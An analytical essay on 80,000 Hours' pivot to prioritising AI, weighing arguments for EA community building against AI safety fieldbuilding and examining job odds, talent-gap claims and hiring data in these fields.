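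AI had been 80,000 Hours' top problem for nine years, and its advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI. The bigger change was that it said it would focus less on "broader community building around effective altruism" and do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected, and said it was glad that others, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Animal Advocacy Careers, were working on them.

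80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcasts online and continued to list jobs in other fields, though with a higher bar. It went ahead with its career guide, and it still covers biosecurity where that overlaps with AI. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it related to AI.

In a May 2026 strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) called the existential-scale risks from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". That meets the first half of the exception. The second half requires AI to remain the most pressing problem, but if AGI is close and the decisive years come within a decade, it only has to remain so until then. A community's ability to switch causes in 2045 would then be worth much less.

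The case therefore depends on when AGI arrives. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in its announcement to "AGI within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave each period a probability of less than half. A later date slightly strengthens the case for EA community building, because new recruits have longer to become useful, but 80,000 Hours did not change its strategy.

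80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course again. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, and mentioned the possibility of new information about AI's trajectory or its own ability to have an impact. The announcement includes no specific tests that an outsider could check. In 2026, 80,000 Hours still called itself cause-neutral and said it would change its work if AI were no longer the most pressing problem.

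### The same multiplier, for one field

80,000 Hours' April 2026 career review of AI safety fieldbuilding applies the multiplier argument to one cause. The evidence is better than in the older EA profile, whose estimate of scale was largely a guess. 80,000 Hours cites the field's growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, though it credits part of this growth to public interest in AI. It also interviewed leaders of organisations in the field, who broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should be fieldbuilding instead. 80,000 Hours labels the new review "in-depth", unlike the EA profile.

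80,000 Hours also cites the Tarbell Fellowship as an example of fieldbuilding that creates new kinds of work. The fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. A course that produces another applicant for a crowded research job may add little, but Tarbell's fellows do work that might not otherwise exist. People doing direct work can also help build a field, since an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students.

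The flexibility argument is missing from the new review. 80,000 Hours does call fieldbuilding "a flexible career path", but it uses the phrase to mean that the work suits people with many kinds of talent, not that recruits could move to another problem.

That makes mistakes about the cause more damaging. Some critics think AI safety has done more harm than good, by advertising AI's economic potential or by associating safety with liberal politics. If they are right, an AI safety fieldbuilder multiplies the harm. 80,000 Hours replies that critics can support the specific work they think is beneficial, and that it has seen many do so. This is a fair answer for someone who already has a view about which work is beneficial, but not for a newcomer who has to trust the field's judgement. An EA community builder spreads the risk over several causes, but sends some recruits to less pressing ones.

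### 80,000 Hours as a way into effective altruism

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 16% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts, and 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. About a quarter of the newest members had first heard of EA there. 80,000 Hours sent many of its readers to the survey, but without them the 16% and 59% figures fall only to about 12% and 53%.

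80,000 Hours' decision affected other organisations too. One forum commenter was convinced the new direction was valuable, but would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with at least a small version of the old 80,000 Hours continuing under its own name. The commenter argued that newer groups could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and trust. The commenter also said that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experienced people in nuclear and biological security to be at their most effective now, whether or not those people believed in short timelines.

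A staff member replied on the forum that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the main question was what to do with its existing staff and site, which did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member agreed about nuclear and biological risks and pointed out that the career guide would stay central. They also conceded that a narrower focus might reach the traditional audience less well and perhaps even reduce 80,000 Hours' impact on AI.

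Another critic, a self-described newcomer, accepts in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* (2025) that the change might be justified, but objects to the lack of transparency and community input in how 80,000 Hours made the decision. 80,000 Hours did publish its reasoning, but only after it had decided.

Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' website director, guessed that the organisation's contribution to EA's growth would fall "at least slightly". She had already dropped an update of the profile on building EA so that she could work on AGI, which helps to explain why that page is so old. But 80,000 Hours had no plans to link to the EA community less, and expected many readers to keep finding it. In Koehler's five years at the organisation, growing EA had been a side effect of helping people into high-impact careers, and sometimes a convenient proxy for impact, but never a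 target in itself.

It will be hard to tell from the numbers whether she was right. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours cut back its marketing for newsletter subscribers, and it said this was the main reason that subscriber growth slowed and website visits fell. If fewer people find EA through the site, the marketing cut may explain much of that decline.

### Is the analysis done?

Matt Reardon's *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. Reardon regards comparing causes as the core of EA, and thinks 80,000 Hours was in effect saying that "the analysis is done". He worries that people who focus on AI safety for long enough will forget why they chose it. He also worries that organisations that seek influence first may never use it, or may hire people who don't share their original purpose. His evidence is mostly personal impressions, including several conversations with people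 who had finished BlueDot's course and still seemed unaware of existential risk as a concern.

Koehler shared several of these worries but said he was wrong about 80,000 Hours. She said any organisation needs a practical stand-in for doing good, and 80,000 Hours had changed its target from career changes in general to helping people work on AGI. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had recently spent several weeks considering which AI problems to prioritise, including AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Her team wanted readers to learn to think in an EA way as well as to take AI seriously, and accepted that the more complicated site would lose some readers.

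Her reply shows that 80,000 Hours is still setting priorities within AI, but it does less to answer Reardon on how AI compares with other problems. People working on AI would have a good chance of noticing if the risk turned out to be smaller than it looked, but 80,000 Hours has largely stopped researching careers in other areas, so it would be less likely to notice if another problem became more pressing than AI. Its cause-neutrality now relies heavily on other people to tell it when to change its priorities.

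### What effective altruism could still add

Koehler argued in a 2025 memo that teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community also helps AGI go well. This was her own view, though it shaped her team's strategy. Nobody has a dependable plan for AGI that more people could carry out, so those working on it have to keep checking whether their work helps. They will also face new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, in a field full of money and hype. Koehler thought EA was at least somewhat good at preparing people for this, and saw no better candidate. The rationalist community (a neighbouring movement concerned with clear thinking) was less focused on doing good, and professional AI safety researchers seemed less inclined to go back to first principles.

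This brings the flexibility argument back on a smaller scale, because even if AI is certain to remain the top problem, nobody knows which work on it will matter most. A weakness of the argument is that EA may not create the qualities Koehler wanted. One reader of the memo thought that teaching the concepts achieves little by itself, and that EA mainly finds people who already think this way and connects them. That would still be useful, but the number of such people would limit outreach.

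MacAskill went further in October 2025, proposing that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected questions such as AI welfare, concentration of power and the governance of space, while continuing its older work. Some people instead saw EA as a legacy movement that could fade now that AI safety had its own institutions, and others wanted to return to causes such as global health. MacAskill suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more. Because the new areas had few jobs or fellowships, most people interested in them would have to work elsewhere and be ready to switch.

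A commenter replied that people who have built skills and connections in one area should be cautious about moving to another, because they could lose hard-won progress. MacAskill answered that if the movement's priorities are wrong, it loses a meaningful share of the good it could have done. Both costs are real, and a community that follows every new idea would lose much of the value of its members' experience.

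His proposal was not mainly a case for recruiting more people. MacAskill still thought growth extremely valuable, but put improving the movement's culture ahead of it, because recruitment takes years to pay off. In a footnote, he sketched a simple production function:

*V* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

Here *V* is the good the movement does, *K* its money, *L* its labour, and *A* its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α (between 0 and 1) sets how much money matters relative to labour. If money and labour both double, a given improvement in *A* is worth twice as much. MacAskill expected both to grow quickly and thought few people were working on *A*. The formula doesn't show that anyone knows how to improve a movement's culture, and he admitted he had thought less about solutions than about the problem.

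Timing also affected MacAskill's view of student groups. A typical member is about 20 and needs around three years to contribute to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would start in 2028 at the earliest. MacAskill thought this favoured problems that would still matter after the technical ones were settled. AI safety groups had replaced EA groups on many campuses, and he thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it had happened, though he took seriously the point that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom in interest. He wanted universities to have both where possible.

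80,000 Hours has not taken up community building again, though in 2026 it still described itself as "part of the EA ecosystem", with an audience much wider than the movement. Others have started to work on community building. In March 2026, Reardon announced a project to revive in-person EA communities and began looking for a co-founder.

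## Job prospects, personal fit and the costs of the path

80,000 Hours ranks career paths with personal fit held equal, so a high rank means that someone who fills the role well does a lot of good. The ranking doesn't account for your own chance of getting the role. In its review of EA fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours warns that most people are not a good fit for most of these jobs. Employers want people who have the right skills, suit the team, know the movement well and can excel almost immediately with little supervision. Without strong evidence that you meet this description, 80,000 Hours suggests expecting no more than about a 5% chance of getting a specific job. It also advises against making plans that depend on one of these jobs before you have an offer.

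Employers have trouble finding suitable people, which partly explains both the low odds of being hired and the path's high ranking. Someone who does suit them is hard to replace and so makes a bigger difference by taking the job, but the ranking is of little use to everyone else.

### What a 5% chance implies

If every application has a 5% chance and the results are independent, the chance of at least one offer from *n* applications is 1 − 0.95^*n*. You would need 14 applications for an even chance and 45 for a 90% chance. Few of these jobs are open at any one time, so 45 applications could take years.

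It is too optimistic to treat applications as independent, because you bring the same strengths and weaknesses to each one. Suppose instead that a quarter of applicants have a 17% chance at each job and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but an applicant who doesn't know which group they are in is much less likely to find a job over a long search than if everyone had a 5% chance.

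| Applications | Chance of an offer if each has an independent 5% chance | Chance of an offer with the two kinds of applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% |
| 45 | 90% | 52% |

In the second case, someone with ten rejections is probably in the weaker group, and their chance of getting the next job falls to about 2%. The split is invented, but a run of rejections from similar employers is still a reason to lower your estimate of your fit.

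The 5% figure may be a little generous. In *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022), the Centre for Effective Altruism analysed 12 of its own vacancies from 2021 and early 2022, which drew about 54 applications each. Seven were full hiring rounds, which led to seven hires, or about 1.9% of applicants. The other five were open invitations to express interest and led to no hires. Some applications were incomplete or showed no familiarity with EA, so serious candidates had better odds. Among those who passed the initial screening in the full rounds, about 4% got the job.

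These odds are not extraordinary. For a product manager role, the Centre hired one of 52 applicants (about 2%), while technology companies in a comparison dataset hired about 4%. However, few people plan their lives around vacancies at a single technology company.

### The dispute over talent gaps

Many people planned around EA jobs, partly because of the phrase "talent gaps". In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours urged readers to focus less on shortages of money and more on shortages of people. Some readers concluded that any capable person who wanted to help would find a job.

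In February 2019, a pseudonymous forum user described testing that idea in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The user had ranked 16th of around 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Over 12 months they applied for 20 positions in movement building, grantmaking and work on the long-term future. They withdrew from three of the application processes and got no offers. The application times they listed add up to nearly 300 hours.

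That result is consistent with the 5% figure. Even if the chances were independent across applications, 36% of people who made 20 applications would get no offers. At 15 hours per application, a 5% chance means 300 hours per expected offer, which is reasonable for a job that lasts several years. A 1% chance means 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

The author partly blamed 80,000 Hours for how often they had applied. They had read most of its advice, been to several conferences and talked to dozens of people, and had come away thinking that EA organisations were desperate for staff. They accepted some of the blame for this, but wrote that 80,000 Hours had emailed them about jobs at EA organisations and never about one in biosecurity, which they considered about as valuable. Without such suggestions, they would have had to search a large and unfamiliar field alone.

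80,000 Hours had tried to correct the misunderstanding three months earlier, in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It admitted partial responsibility for the confusion and explained that fields lack specific skills, not talent in general. The rarer the skill, the harder it is to hire for, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people *can't* easily contribute. A typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as average would reject most of them. 80,000 Hours added that universities, governments and companies could take on far more people than EA organisations.

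A staff member repeated much of this in a comment under the 2019 post. The coaching team could speak to only a small fraction of applicants and concentrated on people who could excel in one of the priority paths, a list 80,000 Hours had published the year before. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to its 2015 article that the page might be misleading without the later clarifications.

The clarification was right about hiring, but it came three years after the original message, and someone who had followed 80,000 Hours closely still had the wrong idea. 80,000 Hours had also suggested that employers publish how many people apply for each job they fill. The Centre for Effective Altruism's figures are of this kind, and such figures would have helped the 2019 author more than a better definition of "talent gap".

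### Ngo's case for starting elsewhere

In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, meaning the skills, connections, reputation and savings that help a person do more good later. He thought they could usually do this better outside EA organisations, because most of the best mentors were elsewhere.

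He acknowledged that his argument depends on some assumptions. One is that the most important skills transfer between employers, so that someone who has led a team in a company can lead one at a charity. Another is that people do much less good in their first few years than they can later. He guessed that new graduates need so much supervision that they take six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, but called this guess "very uninformed". He also guessed that the same person might be over ten times as valuable after building expertise elsewhere, though he was very unsure of this.

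Ngo expected jobs to still be available when these people returned, because he thought the number would keep growing, especially for people who needed little supervision. If EA organisations favoured insiders, he thought that was more reason to have people working elsewhere. He was more concerned about the risk that people would lose their motivation or values, and he accepted that some excellent candidates should go straight into EA jobs.

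Ngo also explained why correcting the articles might not be enough. The people giving advice in the movement tended to work at its organisations, so newcomers admired those jobs whatever advice they received. Each organisation also had an incentive to encourage as many applications as possible, which made the jobs look desirable and prestigious. He had once assumed that getting into AI safety would be easy, and he thought he had picked this up from other students, not from 80,000 Hours.

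The practical disagreement with 80,000 Hours is smaller than it looks, because its EA review advises readers to build career capital for other paths at the same time and recommends technology startups with 10–100 staff as a place to learn. Ngo's advice is also more robust than his numbers, since someone who is rejected everywhere after three years in a good outside job still has that job.

Its weak point is that Ngo was thinking about what the movement would need in 10–20 years, whereas 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI will probably arrive within a decade. Kairos estimated in 2026 that the most promising 10–30% of participants in its programmes were starting to have an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it had once expected. Kairos has an interest in early-career training paying off quickly. Still, a decade of preparation is harder to defend than it was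 in 2019, though two or three years may be fine.

### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

In 2026, 80,000 Hours again reported a shortage of people, this time in AI safety fieldbuilding. The estimate of about 2,000 research fellows compared with 300 others comes from Kairos and Constellation's post *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. The post announced a new programme for generalists, who manage projects, run organisations and organise training.

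The 300 non-researchers include journalists, policy staff and company founders, so few of them will become fieldbuilders. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the existing fieldbuilding programmes led to only five to ten hires a year. But the ratio of researchers to non-researchers in training doesn't by itself show a shortage of non-researchers, because a field might need more researchers. Kairos and Constellation counted a few thousand people doing AI safety research and a few hundred doing everything else, so the share of non-researchers in training was roughly the same as in the workforce.

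Their evidence from hiring is better. Research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five met the core requirements. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example from IAPS, an AI policy institute. One round of its three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when IAPS advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied. This comparison is lopsided because it counts all the applicants for the fellowship but only the qualified applicants for the job.

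The market still looks crowded to applicants. Siobhan Ball's *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025) described about 25 applications in roughly half a year, each competing with hundreds of others and one with more than 1,200. Ball thought most of the jobs were ordinary marketing or fundraising roles that many people could do well enough. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked how work could be neglected when each vacancy seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials.

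Both sides can be right. If 300 people apply and three meet the requirements, the employer has almost no choice, each of the three has a good chance, and the other 297 have almost none. The average chance of one in 300 doesn't describe any applicant's chances. The 297 usually lack something harder to see on a CV than a degree. Kairos and Constellation say that organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but that a programme manager has to understand AI safety well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

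Some independent evidence of hard-to-fill jobs comes from another field. In reply to Ball, a representative of Animal Advocacy Careers said that between 2021 and 2024 employers had to readvertise 18% of the roles it classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of other roles. However, its definition of high-impact included roles with a known skill shortage, so some difference was inevitable.

Employers may also be too demanding. People learn how AI safety works mainly by working in it, so requiring that knowledge excludes many who could learn it. Training them takes managers, who are scarce too. The person who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts similarly concluded, in a comment on the 2019 post, that the organisation had plenty of strong applicants but little capacity to use them.

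A crowded market also reduces your counterfactual impact if you do get the job, because the runner-up would have done some of the same good. In a 2024 survey quoted in reply to Ball, leaders in the movement valued the gap between their first and second choices for a job at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball objected that the survey had only seven respondents. Another commenter doubted that hiring tests were precise enough to identify the best candidate, and thought different tasks might well produce a different winner. If so, the typical gap between the top two candidates is smaller than employers think.

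The shortage may not last. By summer 2026, Kairos reported that several programmes had begun training generalists and that many people were moving over from research. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme announced by Kairos and Constellation. Twenty-seven people is several times the five to ten annual hires the two organisations had estimated, though not all of them will stay in fieldbuilding. Applications to SPAR, Kairos's research mentorship programme, also rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though many of the additional applications were weaker. The jobs that are hardest to fill in 2026 may not be the hardest to fill by the time a student who starts preparing now graduates.

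### What fieldbuilding does for your career

One of these jobs may not help you much in finding your next one. A hiring manager outside AI safety will understand a published paper or a job in a senator's office, but may have no idea what organising an AI policy fellowship involves. 80,000 Hours says fieldbuilders also tend to learn many subjects shallowly, have less work to show and get less guidance from experienced colleagues. Ball mentioned a woman who had spent eight years at a leading EA organisation and was struggling to find her next job even within the movement.

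The path also has career benefits. Fieldbuilders meet many people, and their projects can grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two, which advances the founders' careers. 80,000 Hours also expects social and entrepreneurial skills to be harder to automate than most. Technical jobs have a higher median salary, but fieldbuilding can pay well. In 2026, Kairos offered generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

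On balance, 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than the other way round. If you are equally suited to both, that favours starting with direct work, since it keeps more options open.

### Local groups as a trial

Building the community part-time avoids most of these downsides. Local and student groups run talks, discussions and social events for people interested in effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours calls organising one "probably one of the highest-impact volunteer opportunities we know of". Students are unusually well placed to do this because they spend a lot of time with talented people who haven't yet settled on a career. They also give up little direct work by spending a few evenings a week on a group.

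Running a group is also a low-commitment way to test your fit. You find out whether you can manage volunteers and whether people come back, and employers see your work. Jake McKinnon led Stanford's EA group before joining 80,000 Hours, and the MATS fellowship began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. 80,000 Hours chose to mention these successes, and it acknowledges that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers.

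Doing this full-time is riskier. Paid organisers can build good connections within the movement, but 80,000 Hours warns that the job is harder to use as a credential outside it than many alternatives.

### How recruiting can backfire

A community builder's mistakes affect other people's careers. 80,000 Hours warns that you might steer someone away from better work, bring in someone who does a bad job and alienates potential allies, or put people off with poor advice or a bad first impression. The most capable people may be the easiest to lose, since they have high standards and plenty of other options.

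80,000 Hours has seen all of these happen but thinks they are much rarer than the benefits. It argues that fieldbuilding mostly prompts people to think harder about their choices, that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad introduction.

The talent-gap episode is a counterexample to the second claim. The 2019 author discovered only after a year of rejections that the advice didn't suit them. Another applicant commented on the post that more than 20 failed applications had worsened their depression and anxiety, and that they had gradually stopped thinking of themselves as an effective altruist, although EA had been the biggest thing in their life.

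On first impressions, 80,000 Hours concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Recruiters hear less from the people they put off than from those they helped, so their own experience will make the harm look rarer than it is. A recruiter can reduce that harm by telling newcomers the odds before they start applying. The newer review of AI safety fieldbuilding has no equivalent of the 5% warning, and tells readers they don't need any specific experience or credentials.
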